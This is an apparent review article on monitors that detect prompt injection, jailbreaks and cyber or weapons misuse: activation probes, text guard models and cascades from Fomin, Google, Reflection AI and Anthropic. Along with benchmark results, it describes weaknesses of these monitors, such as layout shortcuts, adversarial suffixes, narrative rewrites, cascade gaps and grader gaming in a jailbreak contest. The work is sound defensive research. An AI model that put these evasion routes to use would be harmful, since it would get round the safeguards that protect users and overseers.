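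To find out which information the probe relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. The features are easier to interpret than the original numbers because many correspond to a recognisable concept. Fomin trained a linear classifier on them and measured how much of each feature's weight survived when a data set was missing. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without data set $i$, the retention is

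$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature with a weight of 2.0 might drop only to 1.9 or 1.8 when either of two data sets is left out, but to 0.3 when a third is left out. Its retention is then 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15, so most of its weight depends on that third data set. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

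A feature with low retention is not always spurious. If one data set supplied nearly all the attacks through tool outputs, a feature that really detected such attacks would lose its weight without that data set. Removing the 14 shortcut features on Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.001 because other features made up for them. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts caused the fall.

Seven standard remedies changed the overall result by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. They included giving small data sets more weight, balancing the types of attack, and training a network to hide which data set a prompt came from. Deleting the shortcut features on Gemma produced the largest gain.

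Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the data set did more harm than any other remedy. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on emails from the LLMail-Inject contest but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Evidently the directions that identify a source also carry information about attacks, so a developer cannot simply remove them.

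### The probe against three text detectors

Fomin compared the Llama probe with PromptGuard 2, Llama Guard 3 (a Meta model with eight billion parameters that labels conversations as safe or unsafe), and a prompted judge (Llama-3.1-8B itself, instructed to classify each prompt). At a threshold of 0.9, the probe had a false positive rate of 3.7%, close to Llama Guard's 3.0%. It caught more jailbreaks than Llama Guard (59.5% versus 28.9%) but fewer plainly harmful requests (64.7% versus 97.4%).

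The table shows recall when Fomin adjusted the probe's threshold to match each text detector's false positive rate, which was 0.4% for PromptGuard 2, 3.0% for Llama Guard and 4.4% for the judge.

| Attack type | PromptGuard 2 | Probe at 0.4% | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at 3.0% | Judge | Probe at 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful request | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
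| Jailbreak | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Injection in a document or email | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Injection in a tool output | Not tested | 24.3% | Not tested | 87.9% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| Attempt to extract a secret | 100% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

Llama Guard looks for harmful content, which jailbreaks disguise and injections may not contain. PromptGuard and Llama Guard cannot represent tool descriptions, so Fomin left them out of the test on tool outputs.

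The text detector PromptGuard caught 37.3% of injections in documents and emails, compared with 20.5% for the probe. This contradicts Fomin's summary, in which the probe does better than all three text detectors on injections at equal false positive rates. PromptGuard also did much better than the probe on jailbreaks. The difference matters for a service that screens all its traffic and needs few false alarms.

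The judge's results depended heavily on its instructions. In a separate test, four versions caught between 11% and 93% of injections, and the one that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. The best practical version caught 46.0% with a false positive rate of 3.5%. The probe caught 68.2% at about the same false positive rate, so it still did better, but by much less than in the table.

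### Who was tested on unfamiliar data

Fomin applied the held-out condition only to the probe, retraining it without each data set in turn. The text detectors were used as their developers had released them, so they may have been trained on some of the test data.

This had certainly happened with one other detector in Fomin's study. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, notes that the company deepset trained its detector on part of a data set that is also in Fomin's benchmark. On the rest of that data set, deepset's detector caught 98.3% of injections, while two versions of Protect AI's detector caught 41.7% and 36.7%. It is less clear whether PromptGuard 2's training data overlapped with the benchmark. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* lists open collections of injections and jailbreaks among the training data for the first version, but for the second Meta mentions only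 a large collection of known attacks. There is less reason to suspect overlap with Llama Guard, because Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* says its training data came from a collection of conversations outside Fomin's benchmark and from examples that people wrote or models generated.

PromptGuard caught every attempt to extract a secret, but a single phrase in the system prompt may have been enough to trigger it. All of those attempts used the same system prompt about protecting a password, and the detectors from Protect AI and deepset also caught 100% of them.

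The set-up also favoured the probe because in each round it trained on 16 other data sets from the same benchmark, which often included the type of attack being tested. When Fomin held out all the plainly harmful requests together, the probe's recall on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, though its results for jailbreaks and injections hardly changed. The comparison can therefore help someone choose between released detectors and a probe they train themselves, but it cannot show whether activations generalise better than text.

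Text classifiers have trouble with unfamiliar data too. Akhi fine-tuned one that was 100% accurate on a random split but 75.5% accurate when training left out three types of attack. Flagging every prompt in the second test would have been 66.0% accurate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested text detectors on public test prompts and on 145 newly written ones. One detector, Qwen3Guard-8B, was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts.

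### Training both detectors on the same data

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, made a more even comparison between probes and a simple text classifier based on weighted word counts. They trained both on the same runs from two of AgentDojo's simulated applications and tested them on the other two. They measured the share of successful injections that each detector flagged and took the median over six agent models.

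With a threshold from the training applications, the probe flagged 82% of the injections in the new application and the text classifier flagged 38%. With a threshold set on harmless traffic from the new application, the probe flagged 74% and the text classifier 87%. In this test, the text classifier could recognise attacks in a new application at least as well as the probe, but its scores shifted more between applications.

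Kale and Vishwanath also found shortcuts unrelated to data sets. The usual test for such probes takes its harmless examples from other moments in the same attacked conversations. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts had an AUROC of between 0.91 and 0.98. Kale and Vishwanath therefore paired each attack with the same moment from a run without an injection. The standard probe flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

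Fomin's remedies had failed, but adding such pairs and notices to the training data worked. The two false positive rates fell to 17% and 11% in applications the probe had been trained on, and to 6% and 10% in new ones. In the new applications, however, the probe caught 58% of plainly written injections at the same threshold, instead of 95%.

Adding only attack examples to the training data can create a new shortcut. Akhi added 24 examples of encoded or split-up attacks, and recall on encoded attacks with unfamiliar layouts rose from 23% to 96%. But the share of harmless encoded text that the classifier flagged also rose, from 8% to 91%, because the training data contained no harmless examples in that form.

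### Detectors that ignore the rule

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026) audited detectors meant to judge whether a case breaks a written regulation, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Prompt injection poses a similar problem, because whether an instruction is an attack depends on what the user asked for.

The researchers' own probe had an AUROC of 0.952 when given both the rule and the case. It scored 0.955 both when they deleted the rule and when they replaced it with one from another field. With the rule alone it scored 0.563, so its performance depended almost entirely on the case. Some commercial-style guard models never receive the rule. LPG, which does, identified the right clause more than 90% of the time. Yet when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, LPG's verdict changed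 in only 7.1% of cases.

A detector can score well without applying the rule if the violations in a test sound like violations under any rule. Sadhu and colleagues built a test in which each case was a violation under one rule and permitted under another. In one example, the first rule allowed lighter checks on dormant retail accounts below \$1,000 and institutional accounts below \$5,000, and the second rule swapped the limits. Lighter checks on a retail account with \$2,500 would break the first rule but not the second. On 200 such sets, existing probes and guard models had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54. An eight-billion-parameter language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately, but 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step.

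The researchers also tested their probe on 11 collections of compliance and safety data, holding out one at a time. Its average AUROC was 0.728, the same as that of a classifier using weighted word counts. The probe was very simple, built from a few labelled pairs per collection, so a better one might have scored higher.

### Asking the model to classify first

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, October 2026) reports a change that helps probes on unfamiliar data. After the user's message, the system copies the model's working state and adds a short instruction to the copy, telling the model to classify the message. The probe reads the activation at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the copy, so the answer the user receives stays the same.

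The study tested linear probes on 13 data sets, leaving out one at a time. The table shows the average change in percentage points relative to a probe with no added text. For AUROC, one point is 0.01.

| Added text | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Gemma | AUROC, Qwen | Recall at 1% false positives, Llama | Recall, Gemma | Recall, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −9.1 | +17.3 | +4.7 |
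| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 | −8.4 | +17.6 | +4.2 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 | +19.6 | +24.2 | +4.5 |

Meaningless labels improved the AUROC about as much as real ones, so the gain seems to come from asking for a classification, whatever the labels mean. At a strict threshold, the real labels were better on Llama and Gemma. They raised average recall from about 31% to 51% on Llama and from 18% to 42% on Gemma, so even the improved probes missed about half or more of the attacks. The prompts were all in chat form, and David and Fomin have not tested emails, tool outputs or long conversations.

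### Unfamiliar data and deliberate attacks

None of Fomin's tests involved an attacker who adapted to the probe, and Fomin warns that a probe could do well on every held-out data set and still be easy to evade. A change in ordinary traffic can cause both missed attacks and false alarms, as happened with the Enron emails and with long inputs to Google's Gemini probes. An attacker looks only for misses and can keep trying prompts until one gets through, which is how adaptive injections beat the trained prompt detectors.

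If a probe has learned a shortcut, such as treating anything laid out like an office email as harmless, an attacker can use that layout to avoid detection. But better training data would not necessarily stop an attacker with white-box access from finding another way to lower the probe's score. When Sadhu and colleagues used their probe to choose among several answers from a model, the chosen answers followed instructions 5.2 percentage points more often than randomly chosen ones. An adversarial suffix optimised against the probe eliminated that advantage.

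## Google's misuse probes for Gemini

Developers can foresee that some prompts will be far longer than the training examples. Gemini 2.5 accepts about a million tokens, enough for several software projects, while a typical harmful request is a few sentences long. In January 2026 Kramár and colleagues described how they adapted probes to such long inputs. Their probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google drew on the findings for a set of probes it deployed in the public versions of Gemini.

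Google had a particular reason to worry about cyberattacks. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both reached an alert threshold, a warning that a model may be close to giving serious help with high-impact attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, up from 6 for the 2.5 models, but none of 13 newer ones that simulate a whole attack. Google judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the critical level and kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

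Requests for help with cyberattacks are also difficult to detect. An intruder and a program's owner may both ask for help finding the program's weaknesses, and ordinary coding questions, which are far more common, can look similar.

### Short prompts for training, long ones for testing

The probes use activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompt, not the answer. Kramár and colleagues trained them on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They left out long prompts because the activations for a million tokens take so much memory. Training one probe on long prompts, for comparison, took 22 times as much compute.

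The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each was a short request, harmful or harmless, surrounded by open-source code. Other tests covered everyday coding prompts, harmless questions about security, conversations and jailbreaks.

Training starts from random values, so two probes of the same design can behave differently. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set. For a typical design, this lowered the test error by only 0.3 percentage points. Choosing a better design lowered the error much more. The designs differ mainly in how they pool the token scores.

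### How a mean loses a short request

The simplest design is a linear probe with mean pooling. It multiplies each token's activation $x_t$ by a learned vector $w$ and averages the results over all $n$ tokens:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w\cdot x_t$$

Suppose the probe flags any prompt whose mean token score is above zero. A harmful request of 50 tokens that score 6 each has a mean of 6, so the probe flags it. If the same request appears among 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −2 each, the mean becomes (50 × 6 − 900,000 × 2) / 900,050, or about −1.9996, and the probe doesn't flag the prompt. Long prompts dilute a suffix's perplexity in the same way.

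An attention probe tries to give the important tokens more weight. A small neural network first turns each activation into a shorter vector $y_t$. The probe then has several heads, each with two learned vectors: $q_h$ sets how much weight a token gets, and $v_h$ gives the token's score. With $H$ heads, the pooled score is

$$s_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_{t} e^{q_h\cdot y_t}\,(v_h\cdot y_t)}{\sum_{t} e^{q_h\cdot y_t}}$$

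(Harm-weighted pooling is the special case in which a token's own harm score also sets its weight.)

Suppose a single head gives each token of the harmful request 100 times the weight of a token of code. With 1,000 tokens of code, the request has a total weight of 5,000 against the code's 1,000, and the score is (5,000 × 6 − 1,000 × 2) / 6,000, or about 4.7. With 900,000 tokens of code, the request's weight is still 5,000 but the code's is 900,000, and the score falls to about −1.96. Attention therefore delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it, unless the weights are extremely uneven.

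### How a maximum raises false alarms

Kramár and colleagues call their first remedy MultiMax. It drops the weights, and each head simply takes its highest-scoring token:

$$s_{\text{max}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{t}\,(v_h\cdot y_t)$$

With one head, the request in the example scores 6 no matter how much code surrounds it. But a harmless prompt also gets the score of its highest-scoring token, which is likely to be higher in a longer prompt. If one in a million tokens of harmless code scores above zero, a 500-token prompt has a 0.05% chance of causing a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. A threshold that works well on short prompts can be much too low for long ones.

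The design that they selected for most of their later experiments is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. For one head, this is

$$s_{\text{rolling}} = \max_{t}\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

Code outside the window does not affect the average, so a window inside the harmful request still scores 6. If ten tokens have equal weight, and one odd token scores 6 while the other nine score −2, the average is −1.2 and raises no alarm. If the odd token had 100 times the weight of each of the others, the average would be 5.3, so the window helps prevent false alarms only if tokens with accidentally high scores do not also get high weights.

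The table shows how the designs performed on long prompts. The moving-average probe comes from earlier work at Anthropic. It gives half the weight to each new token and half to the average so far, and reports the highest value the average reaches.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
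| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention in rolling windows (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 231 long attacks, of which the mean probe missed 229 and the selected probe missed seven. The two linear probes use the same kind of token score, so the mean probe failed because of how it pooled the scores, not because it couldn't detect the harmful tokens.

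In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the ordinary attention probe missed nearly nine in ten of the long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless prompts, which is what dilution would produce. Yet in explaining why they tried MultiMax, they write that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts.

Google's researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score best, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve arrived at max pooling on its own. The best design it found missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. However, the search used some long prompts to score its candidates, so the result is weaker evidence that short training prompts are enough.

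### Gemini models as text detectors

Kramár and colleagues compared the probes with three Gemini models that read the prompt as text and followed instructions to classify it. One of them was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model whose activations the probes read. The first four rows of the table give false positive rates, and the next five give the share of attacks missed.

| Test | Selected probe | Flash | Pro | Flash-Lite |
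|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Long harmless prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% | 25.50% |
| Harmless security conversations | 11.48% | 19.67% | 13.11% | 14.75% |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% | 11.37% |
| Long attacks | 3.03% | 6.06% | 13.42% | 55.41% |
| Attacks over several turns | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% | 27.41% |
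| Published jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% | 10.64% |
| Requests rewritten as narratives | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% | 41.76% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% | 3.71% |

The probe did better than Flash on long attacks and published jailbreaks, and it raised fewer false alarms on security topics. Flash did better on ordinary traffic, conversations and narratives. The probe's training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may partly explain its weaker results on conversations.

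The probe's main advantage is the computation it saves. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running it takes less than one ten-thousandth of the computation needed to run Flash. One of them has commented, in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that a language model is usually the better choice for classifying text, but that a probe may be preferable in some situations, such as when efficiency matters.

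The difference in weighted error between the rolling-window probe (2.64%) and Flash (2.04%) is uncertain, because the published 95% intervals are wide and mostly overlap. A probe's interval shows how much the error might change with another 100 training runs, while Flash's shows only how much it might change with another sample of test prompts. Kramár and colleagues also chose the rolling-window probe after seeing the designs' test results. They rejected a variant with a slightly lower error, 2.50%, because its interval was wider.

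They write that this variant outperforms all the language models, but Flash and Pro both have a lower weighted error than any of the probes. The evidence better supports their more modest claim that the best probes perform about as well as Flash and Pro.

The comparison may also favour the probes somewhat, because the researchers could set each probe's threshold to minimise the weighted error, whereas the Gemini models gave only a yes or no. The researchers tried eight other sets of instructions for the Gemini models, but none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks. They did not train a text classifier on the same 3,175 prompts, so it is unclear whether a detector trained on this data would work better with activations than with text.

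### Why the weights matter

A single ranking requires a decision about how many missed attacks are as bad as one false alarm. Let $A$ be the average false positive rate on ordinary traffic, $B$ the average on harmless security prompts and $M$ the average share of attacks missed. The published errors match the formula

$$E = \frac{50A + 2B + 5M}{57}$$

For Flash, the three averages are 0.5%, 16.9% and 11.5%. The error is therefore (25 + 33.8 + 57.5) / 57, or 2.04%.

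The weights of 50 and 5 reflect how rare attacks are. Kramár and colleagues gave harmless security prompts a low weight because they consider occasional false alarms on them acceptable. Security professionals who use Gemini every day might not find those false alarms acceptable.

Because of the weights, the mean probe had a weighted error of only 6.18% even though it missed 99.13% of long attacks. MultiMax with 20 heads missed none of them, but its weighted error was 38.14% because it flagged most of the long harmless prompts.

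The weights can also reverse the order of the leading detectors. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With thresholds reset for this weighting, the selected probe had a lower error (0.88%) than Pro (0.94%) or Flash (1.32%), but it missed 69.61% of the narratives. The ordinary attention probe tied with Pro while missing 92.21% of long attacks. The researchers raised the weight to 5 because the detectors were missing so many attacks.

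Even with the chosen weights, the probe would flag about 7,000 of every million harmless coding prompts, and Flash would flag about 3,000. Refusing prompts based on the probe alone would therefore block many harmless requests.

### A cascade with two thresholds

A probe's score also shows how confident it is, which Kramár and colleagues used to combine it with a larger model. They set two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, on the probe's score $s$:

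$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases}\text{harmless} & \text{if } s\le\tau_1\\ \text{the larger model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

The researchers set the two thresholds separately because the probe may be more reliable at one end of its range than at the other. Placing them at equal distances on either side of the probe's usual threshold would be simpler. Suppose the larger model checks every prompt at first. Letting the probe clear the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts would avoid 1,000 checks and might add no errors. Letting it flag the ten highest-scoring prompts would avoid ten checks and might correct a mistake, if the larger model would have wrongly passed one of them. The researchers repeatedly choose whichever change adds the least error per check avoided, which gives the lowest error they can get for each amount of computation.

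To reach an exact budget, a service may have to choose at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues advise against this because an attacker could resubmit a prompt until the random choice favoured them. The cascade with the lowest error needs no random choice.

With the selected probe and Flash, the researchers got the lowest error, lower than that of either detector alone, by sending about 8% of cases to Flash (an appendix gives the share as about 3%). Sending more cases to Flash raised the error, so the probe must have been right more often than Flash on the cases where it was confident.

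Kramár and colleagues also report that pairing a probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If all prompts cost about the same to check, that would mean sending only about 2% of them to Flash. Pairing the probe with Flash worked better than pairing it with Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. As before, the intervals mostly overlap. The researchers also used the test data to choose the best points on the curve, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new prompts.

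An attacker can get a prompt past a cascade in two ways. A prompt with a middling score must also get past Flash, but one that the probe confidently classifies as harmless never reaches Flash. Cunningham and colleagues handle high scores differently in Anthropic's cascade for Claude, where the first detector passes everything it flags to the second instead of refusing it.

### Jailbreaks and narratives

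Kramár and colleagues applied published jailbreak methods to their short attacks to produce 17,108 test prompts. The selected probe missed 2.41% of them, fewer than any of the Gemini models. Pooling again made a large difference. The linear probe missed 70.48% with the mean and 2.95% with the highest moving average, perhaps because many jailbreaks surround the request with other text. But the moving-average version also flagged 75.41% of harmless security conversations, which made it hardly usable.

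Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a story in which the request came up naturally, and these stories were much harder to detect. Of 431 rewritten requests, Flash missed 20.65%, Pro 33.87% and the selected probe 42.46%. The probe had missed 8.58% of the plainly worded attacks.

Rewriting a harmful request as a story might have made it harmless, so the researchers compared Gemini's answer to the rewrite with the answer that a version without safety training gave to the original request. They counted a rewrite only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful.

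This test used the same rewrites for every detector, and nobody adjusted them to the selected probe. It was therefore a static attack on that probe, although Kramár and colleagues call it adaptive. An attacker who could see the probe's scores, or just its verdicts, would presumably get more than 42.46% of rewrites past it. Nobody adjusted the rewrites to Flash either, so the result does not show that Flash would resist such an attacker better than the probe would.

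In a separate experiment, the researchers ran automated red-teaming on 100 of the short attacks. An attempt counted as a success if the monitor missed the prompt and the model gave a harmful answer. Single attempts succeeded 20% of the time, rising to 26% after the researchers improved the attacking model's instructions. If every request were equally vulnerable, at least one of ten attempts at the higher rate would succeed for about 95% of requests. The real share would be lower because some requests are harder to attack.

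Given the same number of attempts, the attacking model did slightly better when it started fresh each time than when it was told how its earlier attempts had gone. Bayoumi and colleagues had found a modest benefit from reading the replies, so the value of feedback seems to depend on the attacking model and on what it learns. The Gemini monitor was vulnerable to repeated attempts with or without feedback.

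Kramár and colleagues think their new probe designs and the cascade do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite the tests by Nasr and colleagues as evidence that preventing such attacks may be impossible. They suggest combining probes with measures aimed at users rather than single prompts.

### A probe trained on long sessions

In November 2026 Reflection AI published a probe for the same kind of misuse, built on its model Beam. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained it on complete sessions in which an agent uses software tools (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). Half the sessions were longer than about 19,000 tokens, and the longest had 221,000. The probe updates a fixed-size summary of the session after every token, so its score reflects both the current token and what came before.

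A language model divided the sessions into passages and labelled more than a million of these passages as harmful or harmless. The probe can learn from these labels where in a session the harm occurs, so a service can allow a safe refusal after a harmful request. When Alfano and colleagues trained similar probes with a single label for the whole session, the probes were slightly better at recognising harmful sessions but much worse at finding the harmful part.

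They compared the probe with an attention probe similar to the one tested on Gemini, and with Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. All had thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. The last column comes from 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users.

| Detector | Harmful passages caught | Harmless passages flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless coding sessions flagged |
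|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 0.56% |
| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 1.62% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 0.03% |

The three were almost equally good at deciding whether a session contained any harm. The new probe was better at finding the harmful passages, but it flagged more harmless ones than Kimi K3 did. The probe was trained on the labels, while Kimi K3 was given only written instructions, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one with Gemini. Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe on short, isolated requests about cyberattacks at low false positive rates.

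Alfano and colleagues also measured how much the probe slows a real service, which depends on more than the amount of arithmetic. With 64 users at once, the probe reduced the service's token output by 4.8% when it shared a GPU with the model and by 0.6% when it had its own GPU.

Google's researchers tested the probe on jailbreaks by replaying attacks from an automated red-teaming agent that had adapted to Beam but had received no feedback from the probe. Of the agent's attempts, 8.27% had succeeded, but only 0.56% both succeeded and escaped detection by the probe. However, for 16 of the agent's 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack went unflagged.

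## Anthropic's classifiers for Claude

Anthropic's first classifiers for Claude, its family of language models, read only text. The company added a probe about a year later, after further testing exposed gaps in the text classifiers. Both versions are mainly meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google's researchers worked in the opposite order, building probes first and then adding a language model for doubtful cases.

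Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the first version. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks, because making such a weapon takes many steps and an amateur cannot check whether each answer is right. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps. If the steps are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because whatever works at one step works at the others. (The sum also assumes that the attacker tries each step only once, and Sharma and colleagues call their own, similar model illustrative.)

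### Training data from written rules

The "constitution" in the name is a list of the kinds of content that Claude may and may not produce. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content includes ways to obtain restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Developers then use software to translate and reword the examples and combine them with known types of jailbreak, while another model invents new attacks. They also add harmless conversations collected from contractors.

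When a new danger appears, developers can edit the list and regenerate the data without waiting to collect real attacks. The permitted categories supply harmless examples, from which the classifier learns where a forbidden subject ends and ordinary science begins.

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on this data. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer, as Claude writes it, and after every token estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore start reading at once instead of waiting for a check of the finished text.

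### Robust or usable

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively participated. They offered up to \$15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. From usage logs and a survey, they estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours attacking the prototype, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained such answers to all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, requiring about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports. A language model graded the answers, and many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by beating the classifiers, for example with very long answers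 that happened to contain the expected terms.

The prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That was too much for a public service, so Sharma and colleagues trained an improved version with many more harmless categories and new thresholds. They based its classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. With rules about chemical weapons, the new version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations they sampled. With the prototype's broader rules, it would have refused 1.74% of traffic.

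Contest participants attacked the prototype and never the improved version, so their thousands of hours of effort did not test the system with the 0.38% refusal rate. On a sample of prompts from the contest, the prototype's input classifier cut successful attacks from 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut them to 0.5%. The improved version did better, but this was a static test because the prompts had been aimed at the prototype.

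Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later account, is slightly less favourable. It mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Sharma and colleagues report none, so this one was probably found in a later round of testing.

### Judging the prompt and the answer together

An output classifier that never sees the prompt can miss an answer that is harmful only in context, and an attacker can exploit this by getting Claude to write one. For example, "the second one, for twenty minutes" means nothing without the question. An input classifier can miss an attack because a prompt may look harmless until Claude begins to act on it. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit both weaknesses together.

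Some of these attacks also made Claude less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues did not find this very reassuring, because the loss varies so much between attacks that attackers can probably find one that weakens the model less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then reads the answer in that context as Claude writes it. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when Anthropic let it continue into the answer. But a larger model now had to read the answers, which raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%.

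To reduce the compute needed, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. It read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the main classifier. The smaller classifier could not refuse anything itself, so many false alarms were acceptable. It used about a third as much compute as the main one. If the main classifier needed 100 units to read everything, the pair needed about 33 + 10 = 43. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, which made it the obvious part to replace with a probe.

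### A probe that reads every layer

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared probes on a large Claude model with separate text classifiers trained on the same data, about 70,000 prompts. The better probes performed about as well as a text classifier that used 2% as much computation as the large model. Retraining only the large model's last layer did better, matching a classifier that used 25% as much. The researchers did not test attacks aimed at the probes, and warned that probes might fare worse against them because they are part of the model under attack.

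Most of the probes in the earlier experiments read one layer or a few. The probe in the January 2026 system reads them all. For each token, it joins the activations from every layer into one long vector $\psi_t$ and computes a score

$$z_t = w\cdot\psi_t + b$$

In a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, $\psi_t$ has 188,416 entries. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier contests. The all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that used fewer layers missed a larger share.

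Single tokens can have misleading scores, so during training the probe averages the latest 16:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

The rolling windows in Google's probe serve the same purpose. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In use, the probe replaces the window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

### Why a harmless opening should not count against the probe

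The training data has one label for each exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same ordinary question about school chemistry, then one stays harmless and the other turns to weapons. The opening is labelled harmless in the first exchange and harmful in the second. If every token counts equally and the two kinds of exchange are equally common, the probe can do no better than give the opening a 50% probability of harm. It would then score ordinary questions about school chemistry as possibly harmful, whoever asks them.

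Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the penalties. The penalty $\ell$ at each token is the usual one for a classifier, $\log(1+e^{-\bar z_t})$ if the exchange is harmful and $\log(1+e^{\bar z_t})$ if it is harmless. The total is

$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u}}$$

so the tokens that look most harmful to the probe count most. Harm-weighted pooling uses weights of the same form, but it applies them to the scores themselves.

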